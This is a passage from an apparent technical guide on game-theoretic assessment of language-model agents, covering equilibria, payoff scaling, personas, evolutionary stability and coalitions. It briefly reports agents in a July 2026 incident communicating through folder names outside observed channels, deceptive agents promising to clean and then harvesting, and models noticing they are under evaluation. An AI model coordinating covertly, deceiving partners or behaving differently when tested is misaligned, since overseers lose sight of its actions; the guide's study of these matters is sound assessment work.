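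Which equilibrium the agents reach can also depend on their history. In the naming game, agreement on any letter is an equilibrium, and the populations' early rounds and built-in biases determined which one they reached. An analyst can look for such effects by starting simulations from different points. Wellman and colleagues recommend this when using replicator dynamics to find equilibria, since a single run finds at most one.

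When it is unclear which equilibrium the agents will reach, the analyst should report the range. Trivedi and colleagues solved each of their markets twice, once to find a typical equilibrium and once by repeatedly letting each bidder choose the bid that most harmed the whole market, provided the bidder gave up no more than 5% of its best possible profit. In the full market, the result fell from 99.2% to 98.8% of the achievable value, so the choice of equilibrium hardly mattered there.

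### Strategies missing from the table

An equilibrium of the table may not be an equilibrium of the real situation, because players may have better strategies that the analyst did not include. Adding strategies does not always bring the table's equilibrium closer to a real one. Wellman and colleagues give an example with four strategies. If the table contains only strategy 1, a player could gain 3 by switching to the missing strategy 4. After the analyst adds strategy 2, the table's equilibrium moves to that strategy, and the possible gain from switching to strategy 4 rises to 4. Adding strategy 3 raises it to 5. The gain falls to zero only when the analyst adds strategy 4. An analyst who stopped after three strategies would have the worst result and could not tell this from the table.

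The standard way to search for profitable deviations is to train a new strategy to do as well as possible against the current equilibrium, add it to the payoff table and repeat. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes the new strategies as computer programs, which people can read and check. After 20 rounds, the results were competitive with the strongest language-model agent in the comparison, which scored 126.0. An agent trained by playing against itself scored 148.5, so the search had probably missed some better strategies.

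Searches can also become too narrow, because a strategy trained only against the current equilibrium may exploit those opponents and do badly against others. Wellman and colleagues report that in one simple auction game, even adding random strategies could substantially speed up the search. Using several methods is therefore sensible, including asking red-team testers to find a strategy that beats the proposed equilibrium.

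No search can find an action that the simulation does not allow. The agents in the July 2026 incident communicated through folder names in a software service, which an analyst listing their possible actions beforehand would probably have left out. A game that treated the agents as isolated players would have been wrong about both their actions and their information, however many times the analyst ran it. Analysts can discover such actions in logs from live use, and they then need to add them to the simulation and solve the game again.

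## Checking whether language-model agents behave as the game predicts

Solving a game shows what players would do if each pursued its own payoff, but language-model agents often behave differently. In recent experiments, they paid to prevent a disaster that could not happen, and they changed their play when researchers wrote the same payoffs in different units. An analyst therefore needs to test how the agents respond to payoffs before relying on an equilibrium to predict their behaviour.

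### Stated payoffs and revealed preferences

The payoffs stated in a prompt can differ from the agent's revealed preferences, which are the preferences an observer would infer from its choices. An agent whose choices depend on irrelevant details may have no consistent preferences.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested this with a game about a shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, all players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys their savings with probability p.

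If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player's expected payoff is 40 × (1 − p). This is 36 when p is 0.1, so the group does better by contributing nothing. When p is 0.9 it is 4, and the equal split is better. The two payoffs are equal at p = 0.5.

Each group had six copies of one model. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive risk, and Grok 4.20 usually contributed far more. A strong dislike of risk could explain contributing when the risk p is 0.1, but not when p is 0, because contributing then only loses money. The table shows the average contribution at zero risk under three prompts.

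| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and a stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and didn't give the players a goal, so contributing was not necessarily a mistake. Removing the moral language made little difference. Telling each player that only its own cash mattered stopped most of the wasted contributions at zero risk, but Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units when the risk was 10%. With that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

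The researchers also asked the models, in separate calls, whether contributing or keeping everything paid more. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly and changed their answers when the risk changed, but their contributions hardly changed. Asking an agent which option pays more therefore cannot replace observing what it does.

### Changing the units

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, as when converting pounds to pence, leaves a game's equilibria unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also leaves the agents' behaviour unchanged. Pairs of agents running on the same model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma with the same structure as the capacity game. The payoffs were penalties, which the researchers multiplied by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000.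 They ran 10,000 games in five languages and told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish.

In the table, the persona effect is the cooperation rate of "cooperative" agents minus that of "selfish" ones, in percentage points. Penalties count as small if none is above 1.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across scales | Persona effect, small penalties | Persona effect, larger penalties |
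|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37%, 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44%, 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68%, 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40%, 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27%, 91% | −44 | −30 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain any of the five ranges. The average across models moved by only 15 points, because some models became more cooperative at scales where others became less so. An assessor should therefore examine each model separately.

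An agent that behaves differently when the penalties are scaled is not necessarily inconsistent. Suppose it values cooperation for its own sake at 1 unit. In a single round with the original penalties, defecting reduces its penalty by 2 or 4 units, so it defects. If the penalties are a tenth as large, defecting reduces its penalty by at most 0.4 units, so it cooperates. But Grok did the reverse, mostly defecting when the penalties were tiny and cooperating when they were ordinary.

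Part of the result may come from agents mistaking the penalties for rewards. The option counted as cooperation would then look like the selfish choice, which would produce the reversed persona effects in the table. Han and colleagues confirmed that they had scored the games correctly, but their checks did not establish that the models understood the dilemma. The Arabic and Chinese prompts even listed penalties while telling agents to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues also suggest other causes, such as the way models process decimals, and say that their design cannot distinguish between them. Although the finding is strong evidence that behaviour depends on the units, it is weak evidence about the agents' preferences.

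*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, suggests that misreading may also have affected Claude 3.5 Haiku's play in Vietnamese with small penalties. But it found that models respond sensibly to some incentives. In a three-player game, each player could put 10 units into a pool, which the game multiplied and divided equally. With a multiplier of 1.1, a contributor gets back 3.67 of its own 10 units, and with a multiplier of 2.9 it gets back 9.67. Keeping the money is still the better choice in a single round, so the equilibrium does not change, but a contributor loses much less at the higher multiplier. All three models contributed more as the multiplier rose.

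### Personas and wording

Companies often give agents a role as well as a goal. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tests whether the role overrides the payoffs in agents' choices. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, and each chose between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly. The researchers varied whether the agents received a description of their character and whether they saw the full payoff table. They used 53 scenarios and four small open models, with five runs per scenario.

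In 12 scenarios, the payoffs made pollution and inaction the equilibrium. With personas, the models almost never reached it, even with visible payoffs. Without personas but with visible payoffs, Qwen2.5-32B reached it in 90% of runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 65%. Llama and Mistral did not reach it in any condition, so personas cannot have been the only obstacle for them.

The other 41 scenarios make it doubtful that removing personas turned the Qwen models into payoff-maximisers. In these scenarios the payoffs favoured the green outcome, so an agent that followed them would have chosen it. But without personas, showing Qwen2.5-32B the payoffs cut the rate at which groups reached this equilibrium from 96.1% to 16.6%. The prompt without personas told agents to act strategically, which may have pushed them towards choices that look self-interested but aren't.

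The measure also makes small individual errors look large, because all four agents must choose correctly. If each did so independently 64% of the time, the group would succeed in 0.64⁴ ≈ 17% of runs. The study shows that personas can change a group's outcome drastically, but not that removing them reveals an agent's true response to payoffs.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that adding explicit payoffs to realistic stories moved models towards self-interested play. When given only the payoffs, without a story, models chose the equilibrium action in about 91% of 490 prisoner's dilemmas. A test that uses a bare payoff table may therefore overstate how closely agents will follow game theory in real use.

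Other changes of wording had mixed effects. Manoranjan and Gaikwad tried seven versions of the personas and got more than two different outcomes per scenario on average. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) found that describing the same payoffs as gains or losses did not consistently improve play in auctions. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a game in which two players take turns either to claim most of a resource or to pass. Each model's default behaviour in that game was stable across types of prompt. An assessor therefore has to measure sensitivity to wording for each model and task.

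### Responses to opponents

A cooperation rate does not show how an agent responds to others. An agent that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move behave identically until the opponent defects.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues tried to identify the strategies language models follow from records of their play. They trained a classifier on simulated players that followed one of four textbook strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the opponent's last move (tit-for-tat), or repeat a move that worked and change one that did not (win-stay, lose-shift). The classifier was about 94% accurate on simulated play with 5% random errors. They then applied it to language models and kept only the labels it assigned with more than 90% confidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often resembled always cooperate (31.7%), whereas GPT-4o (34.1%) and Llama 3.1 405B (46.5%) most often resembled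 win-stay, lose-shift.

These labels are weak evidence of the rules that the models follow. The paper's conclusion that Llama frequently plays "always defect" contradicts the paper's own results. Ten rounds of play also often fit several strategies equally well. When Han and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models, about 95% of the tit-for-tat labels and 97% of the win-stay, lose-shift labels were given to play that matched none of the four strategies exactly. They take a label to mean only that the play resembles that strategy.

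Controlling the opponent is more informative. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) measured how often models cooperated after the other player had cooperated and after it had defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, so its overall cooperation rate depends heavily on its opponents. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in either case. The final round also matters, because nobody can punish a defection there. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games through the ninth round but in none in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth.

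Huynh and colleagues ran the shared-risk game with one model and five partners that followed fixed scripts in each game. The model made the best possible response in only 186 of 1,000 games. In all 186, the best response was to contribute an equal share, which most of the models tended to do anyway. When the partners always gave the maximum, Grok contributed another 16.2 units on average after the target was safe. No belief about the partners could justify this, but some of the waste may be due to bad arithmetic, because the prompt did not show the running total.

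Good results among copies of one model may not carry over to a mixed group. Groups of six Gemini agents reached the target every time, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent did so in only 11 of 30 games. The Qwen agent usually stopped contributing in the last round, and the Gemini agents had not contributed enough earlier to make up for it.

### When agents can be proved to reach an equilibrium

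Kang (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. The main theorem covers agents that learn to predict how play will continue and eventually plan nearly optimally given those predictions. With probability 1, their play from some point onwards is close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. "Zero-shot" means that the agents need no special training for this.

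To apply the theorem to language models, Kang makes these assumptions:

- The game repeats without end, and every agent sees all past actions.
- At least one player has an action it can afford to reveal. Even if the others respond in their own best interest, it gets no less than the lowest payoff they could hold it to. Rock-paper-scissors fails this condition, because any revealed move loses.
- Each agent updates its beliefs correctly as it observes play, and it never rules out something that can actually happen.
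- Each agent has a finite list of strategies that its opponents might be using. The list includes the true one, and the evidence eventually eliminates any wrong one that would change the agent's decision problem.
- Each agent draws one strategy from the list, with probabilities that match its beliefs, and finds a best response to it.
- The agent then carries out the plan it has chosen.

The assumption that the list includes the opponent's strategy is demanding. If the opponent is also learning, its whole learning procedure determines how it reacts to each history, and a short list of simple rules may not include a strategy that complicated. The theorem also requires agents to find and carry out a best response, and the other experiments cast doubt on much of that ability. Those experiments do not contradict the theorem, since it covers only agents that meet these conditions. The theorem puts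 no limit on how long agents take to reach an equilibrium, and that equilibrium could be a bad one, such as permanent mutual defection.

Kang's experiments used one model, Qwen 3.5-27B, playing against a copy of itself in five games. Each game had 20 runs of at least 200 rounds. Kang compared three procedures. In the first, the model chose an action directly, with its reasoning turned off. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and then responded. In the third, it picked a likely opponent strategy from a list, and the system simulated several plans against that strategy and chose the one that had the highest payoff.

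By the last rounds, all three procedures reached some equilibrium in every run, except that direct choice failed in every run of one game. Kang then described a particular cooperative pattern in the prompt and told the agents to expect their opponent to follow it. Agents that simulated plans followed the pattern at least 99.5% of the time in every game, while agents using the other two procedures never did. When agents had to learn their payoffs from noisy results, those that simulated plans followed the pattern 73% to 79% of the time, and the others at most 15%.

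These experiments show that a planning procedure can make a model act on long-term payoffs when it otherwise would not. Because the prompt supplied the target, they do not show that ordinary agents will find cooperation by themselves. An assessor should therefore find out whether the deployed agents use such a procedure.

### Putting measured behaviour into the game

The practical rule is to measure how the agents respond to payoffs, wording and opponents, and then to use the measured behaviour in the game. Suppose tests show that an agent in the capacity game restrains itself 80% of the time, whatever the other agent does. Two such agents would each receive on average:

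0.8² × 3 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 5 + 0.2² × 1 = 2.76

This is much better than the 1 that each gets in the Nash equilibrium. But a principal who switches to an agent that always grabs would receive 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, leaving the other principal with 0.2. So although the agents show restraint, their principals still face a social dilemma. Simulations can produce the same kind of payoff table for more complicated agents.

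The 80% figure is useful only if it holds under the conditions the agents will meet. Five checks help to establish this:

1. Rescale the payoffs. Multiply them all by the same number, including a fraction and a large number, and ask separately whether the agent understands which outcomes are good for it.
2. Reword the task. Change the story, the option names and their order. Then change the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong, as *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) did by making cooperation the best choice in a repeated dilemma. An agent that still defects may be recalling a familiar game.
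3. Swap the personas. Include a version with no persona and one that states the goal plainly.
4. Change the opponents. Use partners that always cooperate, always defect or copy the agent, as well as other models, and include the final round.
5. Hide the signs of a test. Present the choice as ordinary work with the agent's usual tools. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models occasionally wrote that they might be under evaluation, and warns that they may also notice without writing it.

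If a check changes the agent's behaviour, the analyst should solve the game for the whole measured range. In the example, if rewording moves the rate of restraint between 60% and 90%, a principal who switches to an agent that always grabs still gains between about 1.0 and 1.7. The exact payoffs are uncertain, but the principal has an incentive to switch throughout that range.

### Why results may not carry over to a new model

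Even careful measurements can become outdated when a provider replaces the model. Affonso compared 25 models and found that cooperation had moved in opposite directions at two companies. It fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Defection therefore roughly doubled between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. That is a large change for anyone who relied on the old behaviour, but much smaller than the 33-fold increase Affonso describes.

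Affonso suggests that changes in training caused these shifts, but the study compares finished models and cannot isolate the cause. Some of its comparisons are also uneven, because most of the smaller models played one another, whereas the leading models faced only fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. A model that responds to its opponents could score differently just because it faced different opponents. Not every tendency changes between versions. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of newer models and prompts.

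Assessors can't predict how much a model upgrade will change an agent's behaviour, or in which direction, so they should record the exact model version with every result and repeat the checks before an upgrade, using the same prompts and opponents. When agents belong to different principals, one principal's upgrade can change the game for the others, so the checks should also cover the mix of old and new versions during the changeover.

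## Testing whether a pattern of behaviour is stable

A group of agents may restrain itself today and stop next month, after a few principals change their settings or a provider updates a model. A pattern that survives one kind of change may not survive another, so an assessor should ask four separate questions:

1. Does any agent gain by changing its strategy alone? If not, the pattern is a Nash equilibrium.
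2. Can a coalition, meaning several agents acting together, gain by changing at the same time?
3. Can a new strategy spread when only a few agents use it at first?
4. Does the group return to the pattern after a shock, such as a fault that changes many agents' behaviour at once?

The answers can differ. In the one-off capacity game, mutual grabbing is a Nash equilibrium, but both agents gain if they switch together.

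### Evolutionary stability and the replicator equation

The study of how rare strategies spread comes from evolutionary biology, but it also applies to agents that do not reproduce. Strategies with high payoffs become more common when principals copy the prompts of others who got better results, or when providers withdraw models that lose customers.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a few agents using another strategy cannot displace it. Write E(S, M) for the payoff to an agent using strategy S against one using strategy M. S is evolutionarily stable if one of these conditions holds for every alternative M:

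- E(S, S) > E(M, S)
- E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M)

While strategy M is rare, almost every agent meets users of strategy S, so payoffs against S matter most. If the two strategies do equally well against S, the few meetings with M determine which does better overall. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also describe a weaker property, neutral stability, which requires only that S does at least as well as a rare M. M can therefore still become more common by chance.

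The replicator equation describes how the shares of the strategies change:

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

- xᵢ is the share of agents that use strategy i.
- fᵢ is the average payoff of strategy i against a randomly chosen agent. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies the payoff against each strategy by that strategy's share and adds up the results.
- f̄ is the average payoff in the whole population.
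- fᵢ − f̄ is positive if strategy i does better than average, and its share then grows.
- Multiplying by xᵢ means that a rare strategy grows slowly at first and an absent one cannot appear.

The equation gives the direction of change more reliably than the speed, which depends on how often principals revise their choices.

### When restraint can spread

Suppose agents from a large population meet in random pairs and play the capacity game for m rounds. Some are conditional cooperators, which restrain themselves in the first round and then copy the other agent's last move. The rest always grab. The table shows each strategy's total payoff.

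| | Against a conditional cooperator | Against an agent that always grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 3m | m − 1 |
| Always grabs | m + 4 | m |

A grabber exploits a conditional cooperator only once, because both grab from the second round on. If x is the share of conditional cooperators, they earn more than the grabbers when:

3m·x + (m − 1)(1 − x) > (m + 4)x + m(1 − x)

This simplifies to x > 1/(2m − 3). With ten rounds, conditional cooperators spread if they make up more than 1/17 of the population, or about 6%. With three rounds, they need more than a third. With two rounds, they would need more than 100%, so they never spread.

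The replicator equation gives the same answer. With ten rounds and a 10% share of conditional cooperators, the cooperators earn 11.1 on average, the grabbers earn 10.4 and the population average is 10.47. The cooperators' share therefore grows at a rate of 0.1 × (11.1 − 10.47) = 0.063. At a share of 5%, the cooperators earn 10.05 and the grabbers earn 10.2, so the cooperators' share shrinks.

With three or more rounds, a population using either strategy alone can therefore resist a few agents using the other, and the starting mix determines which strategy takes over. This assumes random pairing. If conditional cooperators mostly meet one another, for example because a platform groups agents by provider, they can spread from a smaller starting share.

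The calculation leaves out a third strategy. If agents know that there are ten rounds, one can copy its partner until the last round and then grab, which earns 32 against a conditional cooperator instead of 30. Once others expect this, they do better by grabbing in the ninth round too, and García and van Veelen explain how this reasoning removes cooperation from every round. An uncertain ending avoids the problem. If each round has a 90% chance of leading to another, the game lasts ten rounds on average and the threshold is still 1/17.

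### How restraint can erode unnoticed

Conditional cooperation is not evolutionarily stable, even when agents don't know when their interaction will end. In a population with no grabbers, agents that restrain themselves whatever their partner does earn exactly what conditional cooperators earn, so their share can grow by chance. This change doesn't affect how smoothly the service runs or show up in the logs.

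The difference appears when a grabber arrives. It earns 5m from an unconditional cooperator but only m + 4 from a conditional one. If a is the unconditional share of the cooperators, a rare grabber earns more than they do when:

a > (m − 2)/(2m − 2)

With ten rounds, this is 4/9. García and van Veelen call the grabbers' spread an indirect invasion, because it could not have happened without the unconditional cooperators.

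Grabbers do not necessarily take over at this point. They mainly exploit the unconditional cooperators, and as these disappear, the conditional cooperators can push the grabbers back. Solving the replicator equation for all three strategies shows that a few grabbers take over a ten-round game only if a is above 8/9. But a larger shock can tip the group at a lower value of a. The share of grabbers needed is (16 − 18a)/(17 − 18a), which gives these results:

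| Unconditional share of the cooperators | Share of grabbers that tips the group into permanent grabbing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 80% | 62% |
| 85% | 41% |
| 88% | 14% |

All five groups look identical before the shock. Recovery can also be much rougher than the table suggests. If the unconditional share is 85% and a fault turns 35% of all agents into grabbers, the equation predicts that grabbers will reach about 93% before the group recovers. In a small group, the last conditional cooperators could easily disappear before that recovery. To find the unconditional share, an assessor can pair each agent with a test partner that always grabs and count the agents that still restrain themselves.

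Hidden change can also end grabbing. An agent that grabs first and then copies its partner looks the same as one that always grabs. García and van Veelen show that once such agents are common, a newcomer that cooperates for the first two rounds can start lasting cooperation with them. They also report that no strategy, however sophisticated, can resist every indirect invasion if the game is likely to last long enough. Making agents more capable would therefore not be enough to make cooperation permanent. They argue that the level of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise. For AI agents, this would include how principals try out new prompts.

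### Small populations, cycles and chaos

The replicator equation assumes an infinitely large population, in which random effects average out, so researchers often model small groups with the Moran process instead. Each step copies one agent, chosen with a probability that rises with its payoff, and the copy replaces an agent chosen at random. If all strategies have the same payoff, each one's chance of taking over the population equals its starting share.

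*Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* examines a population of 100 agents that sometimes make mistakes. A single conditional cooperator among agents that always defect takes over with probability 0.013, slightly more than the 0.01 expected by chance. Unconditional cooperators can then invade, because one mistake between two conditional cooperators, which copy each other's moves, can start a long run of retaliation. Defectors exploit the unconditional cooperators, and the cycle can begin again. An assessor who observes such a group for a week may see only one phase of the cycle.

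Rescaling the payoffs leaves Nash equilibria unchanged, but in a small population where agents copy successful strategies, larger payoffs make luck less important in determining which strategies spread. Han and colleagues solved an evolutionary model of this kind for 80 combinations of population size, error rate and strength of selection. In all 80, always defecting became more common as the payoffs grew. The language models in their experiment, taken together, showed the opposite trend. The two results are compatible because the evolutionary model predicts which strategies would spread through copying, not how a language model plays when given larger numbers.

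Some dynamics are chaotic, meaning that they follow fixed rules but tiny differences in the starting shares grow until the paths no longer resemble each other. For a single population, the replicator equation needs at least four strategies to produce chaos, but two can be enough if principals adjust in sudden steps. In the version of the capacity game where the service crashes if both agents grab, grabbing and restraining have equal payoffs when a third of agents restrain themselves. If 60% do, the payoff is 2.6 for grabbing and 1.8 for restraining, so principals have a reason to switch to grabbing. If too many switch at once and only 10% still restrain themselves, the payoff is −0.4 for grabbing and 0.3 for restraining, so principals have a reason to switch back. Large steps can keep the group swinging back and forth, and in some cases the swings become chaotic. An assessor may then be able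 to estimate how often the service will crash, but not when it will crash.

### Replicator analysis of language-model agents

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, studied agents that can read each other's programs. They gave each copy of Kimi K2 one of three goals: to maximise its payoff, to do so cooperatively, or to do so with deception where useful. Each agent wrote a Python program to play a ten-round game, then saw its opponent's program and the result before writing a new program for the next game. Every pairing played ten games in each of ten independent runs, and the researchers entered the average payoffs into the replicator equation.

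In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which used the same payoffs as the capacity game, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable. The outcome therefore depends on the starting mix, as it does with conditional cooperators and grabbers. In the second game, the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a grid. Each player has a colour and loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that colour. In this game, agents told only to maximise their payoff took over the population whatever the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that copying strategies are easy to program in the dilemma, whereas the Coin Game needs harder spatial reasoning.

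The paper does not estimate how likely these stability results are to change with new data. It also prints the replicator equation without the brackets around fᵢ − f̄. This is probably a misprint, since the explanation in words is correct, but anyone using the formula as printed would get shares that do not add up to 1.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, estimated the uncertainty in their stability results. They told agents running on Gemma 3 12B to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without. Each game lasted 30 rounds, and each action had a 10% chance of being reversed. The researchers resampled the results 2,000 times and checked each time whether a population of one type would recover from a small disturbance. To check this, they calculated eigenvalues, which are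 negative if a disturbance shrinks and positive if it grows. A population recovers if all of them are negative.

Without messages, the neutral population was stable in 86% of the resamples and the deceptive one in 26%. With messages, the benevolent population was stable in 70%, and deceptive agents died out. Resampling was necessary because some payoff differences were tiny. In the paper's payoff table, a neutral agent earns 2.33 per round against a neutral opponent and a benevolent agent earns 2.34, so whether benevolent agents can invade a neutral population depends on a difference of 0.01.

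Messages had the opposite effect in a game where four agents shared a supply of apples and had to choose between harvesting and cleaning up pollution. When messages were allowed, the earnings of a deceptive agent rose from 3.76 to 7.13 per round, while those of each of the three benevolent agents fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceptive agent often said it would clean and then harvested. An agent in the two-player game can punish a cheat by defecting against it, but an agent that stops cleaning in the shared game hurts everyone. The capacity game with many agents is closer to the shared game, so the threshold of 1/(2m − 3) for pairs may be far too optimistic for it.

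### Evolving populations of written strategies

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) simulated selection directly to compare models from three providers in May 2026. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then turned them into code. Twelve agents using these strategies evolved through the Moran process until one type had taken over. The study had 500 runs per condition, although its conclusion gives a total of 4,800, which would be 100 for each of the 48 conditions.

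In August, a follow-up paper, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), tested models from four Chinese laboratories. This time GPT-5.4 Mini turned every strategy into code, so differences between the models could not come from their coding ability. The table shows how often aggressive agents took over when the models received the standard prompt. The populations began with either four agents of each type, or eight aggressive agents and two of each of the other types. "Errors" means that each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

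| Model | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1% | 44% | 19% | 77% |
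| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 28% | 17% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8% | 35% | 45% | 72% |

Without errors, aggressive agents did much worse than would be expected by chance alone. But each match lasted 1,000 rounds, which strongly favours conditional cooperation. In the capacity game, the threshold is 1/1,997 for a match that long, but it would be much higher for agents that meet only a few times.

Errors removed most of this advantage, and the capacity game helps to explain why. In a very long game with 10% errors, two conditional cooperators keep retaliating for each other's mistakes and average 2.25 per round instead of 3. Conditional cooperators then need a share of about 12% to spread, up from almost zero.

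*Not a Monolith* groups Qwen with Kimi as resistant to takeover and DeepSeek with GLM as prone to it. This grouping holds in the condition without errors, but Qwen had the highest takeover rates in the table in both conditions with errors. An assessor should therefore choose a model using tests with a realistic error rate.

The results were much less clear between cooperative and neutral agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and an equal start, each took over in about 49% of runs, because the two types cooperated with each other almost all the time and earned nearly the same. In the Chinese study, having another model convert about 10% of the strategies changed the most frequent winner in five of 12 cases, always between cooperative and neutral. The share of runs with aggressive takeovers changed by at most four percentage points. The finding that aggressive agents rarely took over in runs without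 errors is therefore more reliable than any count of cooperative wins. Both studies used only one set of strategies per model and prompt, so a new set could give different results.

Cooperation may be less likely in larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users whose assistants played social dilemmas in groups of 4 or 64. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini had written the assistants' strategies, with instructions to be either selfish or collective. Users tended to copy the model and attitude of others who earned more. In the larger groups, the population moved towards selfish strategies, and everyone got poor results.

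Group size matters in one of the games because each contribution was doubled and then divided equally among the group. A contributor got back half of its own contribution in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64. Agents also saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not tell which ones had not. Willis and colleagues describe where selection would lead but not how quickly.

### Whether coalitions can gain

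Replicator analysis evaluates strategies one at a time, so it can miss a gain that requires several agents to change together. For example, the riskiest experiments in the July 2026 incident could be worthwhile only because agents shared the results. A pattern is core-stable if no group of agents can break away together and all be better off.

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 episodes in which agents sorted themselves into teams to answer questions. The main experiment had six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. In each round, the agents considered whether to move, and one could move. The researchers counted a grouping as stable if no agent then said it would prefer another team or working alone.

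This happened in 41.8% of episodes when agents only stated a preference and in 58.4% when they reasoned step by step. It rose to 73.2% under the best protocol, in which agents were told to compare the teams' skills, expected performance and coordination costs. Each figure comes from 400 episodes. The rate fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

Guo and colleagues define core stability but did not test it, since they asked only about moves by single agents. A more basic problem is that, by the paper's own formula, every team member would gain by leaving, yet the average team had 2.1 members. The formula averages the team's best score in each of three skills, subtracts a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for a team of k agents, and divides the result equally among the members. Each of the six agents would get between 0.51 and 0.57 alone but no more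 than 0.19 in any team. The 73.2% therefore shows how often agents stopped asking to move, whether or not they could gain by moving. The models also date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

A proper test would calculate the payoffs when several agents change their behaviour together. The number of cases grows quickly with the number of agents, and ten agents can already form 1,013 coalitions of two or more. An assessor can start with agents that share a principal, a model or a private channel, because these can coordinate most easily. If agents can pay one another, the assessor should compare the coalition's total payoff before and after the change, since members who gain could compensate those who lose.

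### Why convergence is not enough

A simulation that settles down has not necessarily reached a stable pattern. In both studies by Zúñiga Bolívar, every run ended with a single type because the process could stop only when one type had taken over or all the types earned the same.

Other simulations stop too early to show whether a pattern will later collapse. García and van Veelen describe work from the 1990s in which cooperation emerged among agents that began as defectors, but most of those simulations covered only 200 generations. They ran their own simulations for much longer, with populations of 512 and 1,024 and new strategies appearing at a low, steady rate, and cooperation kept rising and falling. In related work, they found that indirect invasions caused more than 80% of the changes from one pattern to another in populations above 500.

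An assessor can make a simulation more informative in several ways:

- Continue long after the results appear to settle, and keep introducing new strategies, including ones that behave identically until someone grabs.
- Start from several different mixes of strategies.
- Include errors, delays and the group sizes expected in real use.
- Replace a growing share of the agents with grabbers until the group no longer recovers.

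The assessor can compare the tipping share from the last test with the share of agents that a single model update could change. If 40% of the agents run on one provider's model and the group tips at 30%, that provider could end the cooperation with one update.

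## Measuring and strengthening the incentives to cooperate

To judge whether cooperation will last, an assessor can measure how much an agent could gain by taking more than its share, then check whether a threat, fine, contract or other arrangement outweighs that gain.

### Measuring the gain from defecting

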